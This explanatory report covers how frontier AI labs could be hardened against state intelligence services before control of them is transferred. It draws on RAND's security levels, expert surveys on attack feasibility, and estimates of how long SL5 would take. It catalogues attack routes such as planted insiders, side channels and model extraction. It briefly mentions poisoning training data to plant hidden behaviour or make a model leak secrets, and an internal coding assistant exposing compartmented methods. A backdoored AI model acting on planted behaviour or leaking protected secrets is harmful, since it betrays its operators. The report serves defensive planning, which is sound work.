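# Securing frontier AI labs against state attackers before control of them is transferred

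## What a transfer of control over frontier AI involves and what has to be protected

A frontier model is an AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI build these models today and decide how to train them, who may use them and how to guard them. A transfer of control changes who makes those decisions. The new decision-maker could be a national government, an international body or another company. Control can change without anything being sold or physically moved.

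Governments have begun to discuss such changes openly. On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump said that the US government might take direct equity stakes in leading AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). These companies hold assets that foreign intelligence services have good reason to steal. Whoever takes control of a lab becomes responsible for protecting those assets, and may find them poorly protected. Hardening a lab means improving the security of its machines, buildings, staff and suppliers so that it can resist a stronger class of attacker.

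### Weights and secrets

Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. For the largest models, the weights fill terabytes of storage. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, explains that thieves would want the weights above all because they are the product of the computing power, data and methods that went into the model. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that cost but still needs the model's architecture (the layout of the network), which he might infer from the weights, and hardware on which to run the model. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word).

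Nobody can recall model weights once they have been copied. A company that offers its model over the internet can refuse a request, log it, close the customer's account or withdraw the model, because every request passes through its own servers. It can do none of this with a copy on someone else's machines. Exfiltration, the copying of protected data out of a system without permission, also leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft for a long time. Even an owner who finds one stolen copy cannot tell how many others exist. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. It cites press reports on a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

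Algorithmic secrets are the methods and know-how for building a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the RAND report on weights, sorts them by the stage at which they are used. Some improve training, such as a new network design or a better way to clean data. Others improve a model after its main training, often cheaply, and others make the finished model faster or more capable in use. These secrets are valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved, about every eight months, the computing power that a language model needed for a given performance.

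These secrets sit in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Some fill tens of thousands of lines of code, while others fit into a few sentences. Participants in RAND's workshop thought that even a transformative idea could leak through an overheard phone call. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find no strong link between how valuable a secret is and how easy it is to defend.

Stolen weights give the thief one working model immediately, while a stolen method gives him an advantage in every later model he builds, provided he has the chips, data and engineers to use it. When control of a lab changes, the new owner can leave the weights on the same servers with the same security, but anyone who resigns or is briefed can take secret methods out of the lab.

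### Attackers and security levels

RAND sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) by the people, time, money and prior access behind them. It pairs each class with a security level (SL1 to SL5), which it worked out with the help of expert interviews.

| | Attacker class (OC) | Security level (SL) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs: one person, several days, up to $1,000 | Can likely stop amateur attempts |
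| 2 | Opportunistic professionals: one capable hacker, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Can likely stop most opportunistic professional attacks |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders: ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million, or one employee with access | Can likely stop syndicates or insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations of leading states: 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state infrastructure | Can likely stop most of these routine operations |
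| 5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states: 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Could plausibly claim to stop most top-priority operations |

RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely" stop the matching class of attacker, but says only that someone could plausibly claim this of SL5. The gap between the two classes of state attacker, OC4 and OC5, is also wide. The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. "Secure against states" may therefore mean SL4 or SL5, so anyone using the phrase has to say which.

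RAND groups criminal gangs and disgruntled researchers together in OC3 because it judges that defending against either takes a comparable investment. "Insider threat" means harm done by, or through, someone with authorised access.

A lab can also have different security levels for different assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that aims to protect its weights at level 4 and its secrets at level 2, because it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights.

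### Forms of transfer

The mildest form of transfer leaves the lab in private hands but places government staff in it or imposes government conditions on it. A 2023 executive order by President Joe Biden, since revoked, required companies that trained large models to share their safety test results with the government. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* counts that order as a step towards "soft nationalization", in which the state gains influence without ownership. The essay also describes a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic's Claude models were already used in classified settings, but the company refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon reportedly pushed back. The essay interprets this as a dispute over who sets the limits on use, which is a question of control even though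 ownership did not change.

Legal compulsion goes further. The US Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the executive branch compel companies to accept contracts that national defence requires, and lets the president direct the distribution of essential materials and services. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how these powers might combine to produce something resembling nationalisation without a change of ownership. If a government project took up the computing power needed for frontier training, private labs could no longer train such models. The paper adds that it is contested whether this is feasible, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

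Purchase and nationalisation work through ownership, and by this measure the proposals of 2026 are modest. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, floated the idea that leading AI companies should give US sovereign funds five percent of their equity, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed in Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026). Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake by early July, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). A five percent holding would not normally let the state decide how a lab trains or guards a model, so it is not a transfer of control as defined here unless it comes with special rights. A majority purchase or outright nationalisation would be a transfer of control.

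A government could instead set up a national project and draw the labs into it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists three routes to a US project: nationalising developers, building a separate government effort, or forming a public-private partnership. It expects a successful project to absorb friendly competitors. The government could offer them inducements such as money, computing power and help with security, or compel them through legal requirements. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that a national project may be the most secure kind, since it can impose strict standards on staff, buildings and networks. It ranks an allied project below that and a corporate one lowest. The ranking covers projects that are already running, and doesn't address how secure a lab would be while it was joining one.

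*An international project to develop AGI*, by the research organisation Forethought, gives the most detailed sketch of an international body. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that equals or surpasses people at all cognitive work. The proposed body is modelled on Intelsat, the international satellite consortium, and would hire one or more companies to develop AGI. It would spread its data centres over the member countries, with half in the United States, and it would encrypt the weights and give each founding member a part. Forethought published the proposal as unfinished work in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026).

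Labs can also merge with each other, with or without a government's encouragement. A merger looks more like ordinary business than any other form of transfer, but it can still put two labs' weights and research staffs under a management that has never protected both.

What moves, in the typical case, differs a good deal:

| Form | Authority | Weights | Staff | Buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government staff and conditions | Partly, on listed matters | Stay; officials may gain access | Officials join the lab's own people | Stay |
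| Legal compulsion | On whatever the order covers | Stay, unless the order demands a copy | Stay | Stay |
| Purchase or nationalisation | Wholly, with a controlling share | New owner, same servers at first | New employer; some leave | New owner, same sites |
| National project | Wholly, to the government | Go to government sites | Move, if they pass vetting and agree | New or converted sites |
| International body | To the member states | Encrypted parts go to several countries | Stay with the contractors | New data centres in several countries |
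| Merger of labs | To the joint management | Each side may gain access to the other's | Two workforces mix | Both sets stay at first |

At least some authority moves in every row of the table. The weights do not have to move, and a government can often gain a say over a model without making a new copy of it. Staff are the least certain to transfer, because a buyer acquires contracts and buildings but cannot oblige researchers to stay.

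### Stages of a transfer

A transfer of any of these kinds goes through private preparation, announcement, execution and settled operation, though a light one may complete them in days. Neither RAND report studies changes of control, but their lists of attack routes include many of the conditions that a reorganisation creates. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted judged that every class of attacker, including amateurs, could use several routes: exposed passwords, misconfigured systems, former employees, and social engineering (tricking people into giving access). These attacks succeed mainly through lapses by the defender's own people, which are more likely when everyone's duties are changing.

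During private preparation, lawyers, bankers or officials ask what the lab owns and how it works. This produces new written summaries of the lab's methods and security, some of them on outside advisers' computers. RAND lists vendors with access to information among the routes of attack, and advisers are in much the same position. Few people know about the transfer at this stage, which helps secrecy but may exclude the security staff who would have to plan the move.

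Once the transfer is announced, foreign intelligence services know that the lab's defences are about to change, and roughly when. Some employees will object to the new controller, others will fear for their pay or their freedom to publish, and rival employers will try to recruit them. Researchers who leave take their knowledge with them, while those who stay and resent the change could become OC3 attackers with insider access. Staff will also expect unusual messages from unfamiliar people about new accounts and forms, which makes forged ones easier to believe.

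A lab is most exposed while the transfer is being carried out. If the weights have to run at a new site, engineers copy them there, and for a while both copies exist, perhaps with others made for testing or backup. RAND warns that if a less secure copy exists anywhere, the weights remain open to theft, however thorough the rest of the security. Administrators create accounts with wide powers to move systems, and old accounts stay open because someone might still need them. New staff are hired quickly, which makes it easier for an intelligence service to place its own candidate, another route on RAND's list. For weeks or months, it may also be unclear who is responsible for security. The outgoing team may believe that its successor is watching the logs when the successor does not yet have access to them.

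Once the transfer is complete and operations have settled, one organisation is again responsible for security. If it has kept records, it can count the copies of the weights and close the accounts. It cannot retrieve what former staff know, but that knowledge loses its value over time, within weeks for some methods and over years for others. The lab may also have become a more attractive target. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that centralising Western development would probably make it harder for China to steal weights, but might also prompt China to try harder.

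### Three possible orders

Hardening and transfer can follow one another in either sequence, or go forward together.

If hardening comes first, the present owner stays in charge until the lab reaches an agreed security level, SL4 or SL5. RAND expects that a lab would need help from the national security community to put all the SL5 measures in place.

If the transfer comes first, the new controller takes over the lab as it is, then improves the lab's security with its own money, staff and legal powers.

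Securing a lab and transferring control of it in step means dividing each process into stages and linking them. For instance, officials might enter the lab as soon as its insider-threat programme works, and the weights might move only when a new site has passed inspection. Such a plan depends on lead times, the intervals between deciding on measures and having them in working order. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list buildings, staff security programmes and supplier checks as slow to prepare. RAND generally advises organisations to complete one security level before investing in the next, but it makes an exception for those that must climb several levels within a few years, because they may have to start the slow measures of the higher levels early.

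A case can fit more than one of these descriptions. For example, a government might take legal authority over a lab in January, spend two years hardening a new site, and only then copy the weights there. The transfer of authority would come before the hardening, but the copying of the weights would come after it.

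## Expert judgment on what it takes to stop the most capable states

Most of the public evidence on how to stop a leading intelligence service is expert judgment, because states do not publish their best operations. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted for its 2024 report on model weights said the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew of had never become public. A count of known break-ins would therefore make the strongest attackers look weaker than they are. For the report, Sella Nevo and five co-authors instead asked experts what each class of attacker could do to a lab, and which defences would stop it.

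### How RAND built its levels

The researchers interviewed 32 people, though their conclusion gives the number as 31. Six were government national security staff who specialised in information security, and six were prominent security experts from industry. Eight ran or helped to run security at frontier AI companies, and six held other senior posts there. Four were independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialised in insider threats. So 18 of the 32 were current or former staff of frontier labs. They know how researchers use model weights day to day, but they or their colleagues would also have to work under any restrictions. Only six worked in government, which probably holds most of the direct knowledge of OC5 operations.

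The researchers used the literature and the interviews to list 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. Four categories cover digital break-ins: running unauthorised code, abusing someone's passwords or keys, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it. The other five are attacks specific to AI, unusual access to data or networks (a wiretap, for example), physical entry, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion. The researchers included an attack if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully. They also included attacks that most of the experts who commented considered new but likely, and a few that some states use but that outsiders cannot check, because several experts vouched for them without public evidence.

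The experts then judged how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker. RAND reported the results as scores from 1 to 5, which show the rough chance that a single operation succeeds against a single target. Each score covers a range of 20 percentage points, from up to 20 percent for a score of 1 to more than 80 percent for a score of 5. The experts assumed that the target was an average technology company with SL1 security, plus any particular defence the attack was meant to beat. An attack counted as a success if it brought the thief closer to the weights, even if reaching them took further steps.

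RAND's researchers showed the experts draft scores, asked for corrections and then held workshops. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. The published scores are therefore a rough summary of the experts' opinions, and RAND says they are not mathematical averages. The researchers disregarded any expert who called an attack infeasible for a class of attacker that had already carried it out.

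By these scores, a company with SL1 security is almost defenceless against a determined state. OC5 attackers score 5 on 20 of the 38 attacks, while OC4 attackers score 5 on nine and OC3 attackers on two. Even a low score can mean serious danger if a state keeps trying. If each attempt independently has a 10 percent chance of success, which would earn a score of 1, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent.

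The scores also determined the security level at which defences against each attack first appear. This is the level matching the weakest class of attacker for which the attack scores above 1. For example, side-channel attacks, which read the electrical, radio or acoustic signals that machines give off, score 1 up to OC3 and 2 for OC4, so protection against them starts at SL4. The researchers then revised the lists of defences with the experts, adding overlapping defences in case some failed and looking for compromises where advice conflicted.

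The scores describe attacks on a weakly defended company, so they do not establish whether a lab with every SL4 measure would stop most OC4 operations. RAND answered that question through those consultations. Its method did not include testing any level against real or simulated attackers.

RAND thinks its assessments may well understate the threat. Capable states probably have methods that no outside expert knows about. They also pay less for each operation than outsiders assume. An analyst might put the cost of breaking into a certain browser at $500,000, but a state that already owns the tool can use it again for much less. The scores also date from 2024, and the researchers marked seven of the 38 attacks, including social engineering and all five AI-specific ones, as liable to change very quickly.

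### Attacks that only states are likely to manage

RAND counts eight attacks that are probably infeasible (a score of 1) for the three weaker classes of attacker, OC1 to OC3, but feasible for states. A ninth, military takeover, also scores 1 for those three classes and scores higher only for OC5.

| Attack | What the attacker does | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate placement | Trains an agent who then gets a job at the lab | 1 | 3 | 5 |
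| Organisational leverage | Uses an investment, grant or partnership to force or trick the lab into giving access | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Evasion of physical access control | Disables or deceives digital locks, cameras and alarms | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Armed break-in | Sends a trained team, which may use violence | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Side-channel attack | Reads signals that leak from machines | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Penetration of hardware security | Drills, freezes or disturbs a protected chip to get at its secrets | 1 | 2 | 3 |
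| Model extraction | Works out the weights from a very large number of the model's answers | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intentional backdoor | Plants a hidden weakness in a security product or standard | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Military takeover | Seizes the site with soldiers | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Most of these attacks need years of preparation or an organisation that carries them out regularly. Many employers screen candidates in similar ways, so a state can train agents for sensitive jobs in general and may have a suitable one ready before it chooses a lab to target. A backdoor is useful only to an attacker who can wait. The export version of a radio encryption standard that police forces use had one from 1995, which became public only in 2023. An armed raid needs trained people whom investigators could trace to their sponsor. Many experts think the weights of a large model are too big to leak through a side channel,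 but an encryption key is small, and a state that captures the key may be able to decrypt the weights.

A lab that wants only SL3 can reasonably ignore these attacks, but SL4 requires defending against them as well as everything else. States also use ordinary methods when those work. OC4 and OC5 attackers both score 5 for deceiving employees, using exposed passwords and attacking software the company has failed to update. RAND's researchers stress that strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another, and each level includes every measure from the levels below it.

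Organisational leverage deserves particular attention before a transfer of control. In RAND's example, an investor promotes a partnership that gives another institution legitimate access to the lab, perhaps through software that the lab agrees to use. Purchases, mergers and joint projects all create such relationships under time pressure.

### What SL3, SL4 and SL5 add

The three upper levels differ most in how far they separate the weights from people and networks.

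| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of weights | A few centrally managed places, on dedicated machines | Physically separate systems with a few defined connections | A completely isolated network, except for models in production |
| Access | Caps on numbers; nobody reads the weights directly, except on an isolated system | Meticulous logs of all access; no personal devices nearby | Supervision of everyone |
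| Output | Interfaces that make copying hard | Limits on output rate, enforced in hardware | Most communication disabled in hardware |
| Independent layers of security | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| People | Background checks and an insider-threat programme | Occasional integrity tests; vetting of investors | Personal protection for executives and key staff |
| Outside standard | US rules for contractors with sensitive unclassified information | The US government's "High" standard for cloud services | Protection equal to that for Top Secret/SCI |

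At SL3, a lab has to assume that an attacker may already be inside, either as an employee or with an employee's account. RAND therefore lets no more than 100 people run their own code on the weights, through a system that restricts what comes out. Up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and only 20 may make copies. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code. Some popular research software does not fit these rules because it gives its users full access to the weights.

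Output limits help protect model weights because the weights are so large. RAND gives the example of a server that accepts any code or data but releases at most 400 kilobytes an hour. That is about 3.5 gigabytes a year, so a thief would need more than 280 years to copy a one-terabyte model. The thief might need less data, since a compressed or partial copy can still perform well, and RAND advises labs to assume that the useful size is at least ten times smaller. At a tenth of the size, the theft would still take about 28 years. An algorithmic secret is much smaller and might pass through the same server in a second.

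A limit set in software fails if the attacker takes over the software. States can do this because they hold stocks of zero-days, flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. At SL4 the lab therefore puts its most important limits into hardware, including the cap on how fast data can leave (an egress limit). It also uses confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted in memory while the model runs. In mid-2024 RAND judged this technology feasible in the near term but not ready for production. It also doubted that cloud providers' standard services could meet its SL4 rules for storing weights.

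The number of independent layers rises for the same reason. RAND calls a layer independent if it should hold even when every other layer has failed. Testers attack each layer separately, and a failure in one counts as a failure of the whole system. If an attacker had a 50 percent chance of beating any one layer, and the chances were independent, the chance of beating them all would be 25 percent for two layers, about 6 percent for four and about 0.4 percent for eight. These numbers are only an illustration, but the benefit of adding layers depends heavily on their independence. One administrator with rights over all eight layers would undo most of that benefit, and the powerful accounts that labs create for a transfer could easily have the same effect.

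At SL5, the weights sit on a network with no outside connection except where the lab serves a model to users. Even people with approved access cannot carry large amounts of data out of the room. SL5 protection has to equal that of Top Secret/SCI, the standard for the most closely held US secrets. Engineers may not plug in an outside device to repair a critical system, and a lab that loses its encryption keys has no other way in. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. It said that labs would have to develop several of the measures, some of which could take years, and the SL5 Standard of 2026 addresses that engineering work.

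The security level a lab can reach after a transfer depends partly on what the new controller plans to do with the model. RAND wanted more research on how to serve a model to customers while meeting SL5, since the service needs a connection to the outside. A national project that kept its best model for internal use would avoid that difficulty, but a company that depends on selling access would still face it, whoever owned the company.

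### Where the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. Some wanted SL3 to be slightly stricter and others slightly looser. They disagreed more fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough to secure a lab against every attacker, including states. Others thought no system could ever seriously obstruct an OC5 operation. RAND does not say how many experts held each view or what their backgrounds were.

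This dispute affects the case for hardening a lab before control of it is transferred. If SL3 is enough, a government loses little by waiting for it, because an ordinary company can implement the measures. If nothing can hinder an OC5 operation, waiting for SL5 adds little protection against those attackers, although SL4 would still help against the much more frequent OC4 operations. The case for a long wait depends on the middle view that SL5 measures are slow and expensive but do work. RAND's levels reflect this view, which may be right, but the interviews are not enough to establish it.

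The experts also split over how many people should have access. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a lab cuts the number of authorised people aggressively, for instance to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND's researchers argue that better interfaces can ease much of this conflict, since an employee who can use the weights but not copy them poses less risk. A transfer would sharpen the conflict, because the outgoing and incoming teams may both need access for a time. If each team had 20 people with the right to make copies, the lab would exceed RAND's SL3 cap.

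Experts also debated output limits heatedly. Supporters called them incredibly useful and said they would barely affect legitimate work, while critics called them ineffective and said they would severely harm it. Opinions on how hard model extraction is ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible. In general, experts disagreed more about OC4 and OC5 attackers than about weaker ones, and more about spies, suppliers and physical entry than about ordinary hacking. The attackers and methods they disagreed about most are also the ones that matter most for SL4 and SL5.

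The experts overwhelmingly agreed that labs need modern, well-built basic security systems and that confidential computing is the right next step for protecting weights. They also generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. They agreed more about which measures belong in each level than about which ones reduce risk the most. A government in a hurry would want to know this, because it would have to choose what to finish before the transfer and what to leave until later.

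### How well the study fits a lab that is changing hands

RAND designed its security levels to prevent the theft of weights, not attacks that alter a model or put it out of service, such as poisoning its training data. A new controller has to worry about both kinds of attack. A foreign intelligence service that cannot steal a model might try to plant hidden behaviour in it before a government starts to rely on it, and a lab could meet every SL4 requirement without having looked for such tampering. A few measures help with both problems. At SL3, for example, a lab frequently compares its security software with a protected reference copy, and RAND notes that the same technique could protect the rest of the system from alteration.

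Most of the analysis also assumes that a foreign state is trying to copy the weights in secret. But RAND warns that labs will find it significantly harder to secure their weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for operations on their own soil, and some of its examples involve states acting at home. For military takeover, it cites the 2021 coup in Myanmar, when the army sent armed soldiers into data centres across the country. For "organisationally approved access", an attack in which some or all of a lab's leaders agree to let an outsider in, often covertly, it cites a wiretap tool that the US Federal Bureau of Investigation could use with a court's permission.

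This limit matters a great deal if control passes to the lab's own government. That government has legal and physical powers that no foreign service has, and the lab will probably need its help to reach SL5. RAND's levels do not address how a lab could get the state's help against foreign spies without letting the state take its weights. An international body would face a similar difficulty, because each of its sites would be on the territory of one member, whose intelligence services the other members might have reason to fear.

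The levels also don't describe a lab in the middle of a reorganisation. RAND considered five settings in which a lab has to protect weights: training, research, internal use, service to the public, and use by a separate organisation on its own premises. The last is closest to a transfer, but the lab still owns the model. SL3 includes a procedure for copying the full weights, for example when a lab sets up a new data centre. Each time, several people must approve, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, and the lab fixes the number of copies in advance and records them. The procedure doesn't cover a dispute between the old and new owners over who holds that executive's authority. Mistakes here would be serious, since RAND gives OC4 and OC5 attackers a score of 5 for finding and stealing a less secure copy.

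Guarded buildings, isolated networks and hardware limits stay with the site, so they would survive a change of owner better than access lists, staff screening and the habit of reporting suspicious approaches, which depend on people and management. At SL3 the security team should have at least two dozen members, or 5 percent of the lab's staff if that is more, and at least one of them should have hands-on experience of attacks at the level of a capable state. If the only such person resigns over the transfer, the lab no longer meets the benchmark. A security review from before the transfer is therefore weak evidence of the lab's security level afterwards.

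One SL4 measure, vetting investors and others in positions of influence, bears directly on transfers. Applied consistently, it would mean checking a buyer, a merger partner or the officials who will run the lab before they gain influence over it. Hardening the lab only after the purchase would skip that check.

### Algorithmic secrets and the movement of staff

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeated the exercise for algorithmic secrets, which they call algorithmic insights. Twenty experts took part, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten in their own time, and the researchers interviewed eight experts individually. The group included many security engineers and security leaders and three specialists in human intelligence, but only one expert in AI research and one in AI safety. It was therefore better placed to judge how secrets leak than how strict rules would affect research.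 The researchers compared how capable the experts thought each class of attacker was with how strong they thought the defences were, and used the differences to correct security levels that looked too weak or too strict.

The final list has 44 kinds of attack, of which 38 came from the earlier report and six were new. Three of the new ones are surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, and looking over someone's shoulder. Another is elicitation, in which a spy draws information out of a researcher through a seemingly friendly technical conversation. The other two are the risk from former employees and a sophisticated attack that poisons a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets. The experts consistently ranked human intelligence as the most serious threat.

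The resulting scale has five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), which match the same five classes of attacker. Each level includes the measures for protecting weights at the corresponding level and adds others, many of which concern compartments, groups of secrets that a lab keeps separate so that nobody learns more than their work requires. At ISL2 the lab informally limits sensitive research to the teams that need it. At ISL3 it defines its compartments, gives them code names, lists who may enter each one and monitors what passes between them. At ISL4 it separates them with encryption and has the operating system block access, so that even a privileged user in one compartment cannot read files in another. At ISL5 nobody may belong to more than one of the top compartments, and the lab buys equipment for different compartments through separate channels.

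Compartments reduce the damage that a spy on the staff can do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a state may place an agent inside a lab and that the lab will struggle to detect him. At ISL4, they aim to limit what he learns to the secrets of one area. Compartments also hinder research, because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. The rule against belonging to two top compartments would be particularly hard on them.

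Compartments also limit what an honest employee can take to his next job. From SL2 upwards, the rule for weights is that they stay on servers and never go on a laptop. No such rule can work for methods, and some people who leave may not realise that what they know is secret. The researchers suggest confidentiality agreements, screening when people leave, and clear warnings about the consequences of sharing secrets. These measures are easier to apply to one departure at a time than to the dozens that might follow an unpopular takeover.

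For this reason, a lab that wants to limit what staff can carry away when control changes has to divide up its secrets well before the change, while staff are still learning them. Compartments that a new owner sets up after the takeover don't affect what people already know. The new owner can still protect weights it finds on a poorly secured server by moving them to a better one, provided nobody has already copied them.

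A transfer also creates reasons to break down existing compartments, since buyers want an overview of the lab's methods and merging research teams need to learn each other's. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a newer problem with internal AI tools. A coding assistant that can read all of a lab's code may reveal a secret method to an employee who is not authorized to see it. If two merging labs gave one assistant access to both codebases, they could join their compartments without anyone deciding to.

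The experts in this study also disagreed, and this time the researchers recorded who took which side. Some participants from traditional cybersecurity doubted that physical measures such as soundproof rooms and shielding against leaking signals were necessary or worth the cost. Those from intelligence mostly considered them essential against states. The 2024 experts may have split along similar lines over SL4 and SL5, though RAND's account does not show this. If so, the advice a government gets on how much hardening a lab needs will depend on which profession it mainly consults.

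Both sides accepted that the strictest rules would be burdensome, and argued mainly about whether the benefits were worth it. At ISL4, staff would have to report certain personal relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel and submit to screening when they leave secure rooms. ISL5 adds on-site living quarters and a ban on remote work involving the protected secrets. People who joined a technology company did not agree to such rules when they were hired, and rival employers would offer them easier conditions. If a lab imposed all these rules at once, under its old owner or its new one, some staff might resign and take protected secrets with them.

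## Estimates of how many years the hardening takes

Only a few people and organisations have published figures for how long it would take to secure a frontier lab against states, and nearly all of the figures concern SL5. Most put SL5 two to five years away at the time of writing. However, the figures measure different things, and several are targets rather than forecasts.

### The published figures

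The oldest and longest figure, five years, comes from RAND's 2024 report on model weights. In the summary, RAND warned that developing and deploying the measures needed against the most capable attackers "may take significant time (e.g., five years)". RAND gave the number as an example, without a method or a range, and the report's conclusion mentions only "years". The figure may be slightly older than the report, since an interim version came out in 2023.

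In the same summary, RAND gave a much shorter estimate for eight urgent measures that labs had not yet fully adopted. It judged that a lab could complete most of them within about a year if it made them a priority. They include gathering all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, cutting the number of people with access, and hiring outside testers who can imitate serious attackers. Most of the eight first appear at SL3 or below, so the one-year estimate is weak evidence of how long it would take to secure a lab against states.

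Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, proposed a faster schedule for SL5 in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a 2025 essay for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. The White House would coordinate a national programme lasting two to three years, and federal agencies would pay for work on hardware, software, staff screening and secure buildings. The full-scale data centres alone would cost tens of billions of dollars. The schedule therefore depends on a government decision. A programme that began in January 2027 would run until 2029 or 2030.

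Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 that brings together engineers from labs, government security specialists and data centre companies. In *Security*, a talk she gave that May, Thiergart (2025) said the group aimed to give US labs the option of deploying SL5 within three years, and ideally sooner. She also said the infrastructure work needed to happen in one to two years. This shorter figure is based on when she believed labs would need the security, because she thought human-level AI might be less than two years away. She didn't claim that labs were on course to have it by then.

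The group's target has since moved a little. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of a technical standard published in March 2026 by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, aims for the option of SL5 by "2028/2029". The end of that range is about a year and a half later than the original date. The draft also aims for a lab to be able to switch SL5 on within six months of deciding to. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, an undated page by the Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the group, gives three to six months for the same step.

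Some parts of the work may take longer than these schedules allow. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that bringing the supply chains for data centres and chips back to the United States "will take years". Thiergart agreed that there was no time for this, and her three-year aim assumes that other controls can make up for foreign components. Anthropic (2026) wrote in the May 2026 version of its safety roadmap that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. RAND's version of SL5 requires such a network, so if Anthropic is right, it could not reach SL5 before mid-2027 and perhaps not before mid-2028.

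RAND has become more optimistic about data centres that only run finished models. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes one that would operate at SL5. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts, connects them with devices that let data flow in only one direction, and uses mathematical proofs to check critical components. RAND says that builders could do this today with proven technology, a large change from its assessment of "currently not possible" two years earlier. "Today" refers to when work could start, since RAND also urges interested parties to begin detailed design and prototyping. The design does not cover training. Its software is fixed and its connections and physical access are limited, so RAND recommends it only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

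| Estimate | What it covers | Starting point | Time or date | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Urgent measures, mostly SL3 or below | Labs had adopted them only in part | About a year for most | The lab makes them a priority |
| RAND, 2024 | Measures against OC5 | SL5 not yet possible | "E.g., five years" | Someone asks for the work and it starts soon |
| Thiergart, May 2025 | Option of SL5 | Most labs between SL2 and SL3 | Three years | Labs and government cooperate; chips still come from abroad |
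| Nevo, 2025 | Option of SL5 | No adequate facility exists | Two to three years | The White House leads and agencies pay |
| Institute for Security and Technology, undated | Switching SL5 on | The option already exists | Three to six months | A lab decides to do it |
| Thiergart and colleagues, March 2026 | Option of SL5 | Slow preparations start now | 2028/2029 | Several open technical questions have answers |
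| Thiergart and colleagues, March 2026 | Switching SL5 on | The option already exists | Six months | A lab decides to do it |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Isolated networks | Early discussions | Probably not within one to two years | Anthropic's own operations |
| RAND, August 2026 | SL5 for running finished models | Proven technology | Building can start now | Tight limits on use |

None of these estimates gives a date for SL4, although a government might reasonably settle for that level before a transfer. SL4 presumably takes longer than the year RAND allowed for its urgent measures and less time than SL5. Thiergart thought that SL5, unlike the levels below it, required industry and government to work together. That suggests a determined lab could reach SL4 without waiting for the US government, but she did not estimate how long it would take.

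### Having the option, switching it on and proving that it works

A lab has the option of SL5 once the buildings, hardware and procedures are ready for it to use. The estimates of two years or more are mostly for reaching this point. Nevo says the government does not have to deploy every tool at once. He wants the United States to have the tools ready in case a model turns out to be strategically important, and he argues that preparing them does not in itself slow AI research.

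Nevo asks that hardware research bring new technologies to at least "Technology Readiness Level 5" on a nine-level engineering scale. At that level, a component works in a realistic test environment, but nobody has yet built the finished product. A national sprint could therefore meet its research goal before labs can buy the finished chips. His plan for buildings has three stages: a feasibility study, small pilot sites that run models but do not train them, and full-scale construction. He does not divide the two to three years among them.

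Switching SL5 on means working under its restrictions. The six-month figure covers only this step and assumes that a lab has already finished the slow preparations. Thiergart and colleagues stress that labs cannot add the necessary capabilities at short notice. If a government announced a takeover and ordered SL5 on the same day, a prepared lab might still need six months, during which foreign intelligence services would know that the transfer was coming. An unprepared lab would also have to complete the preparations, which take longer.

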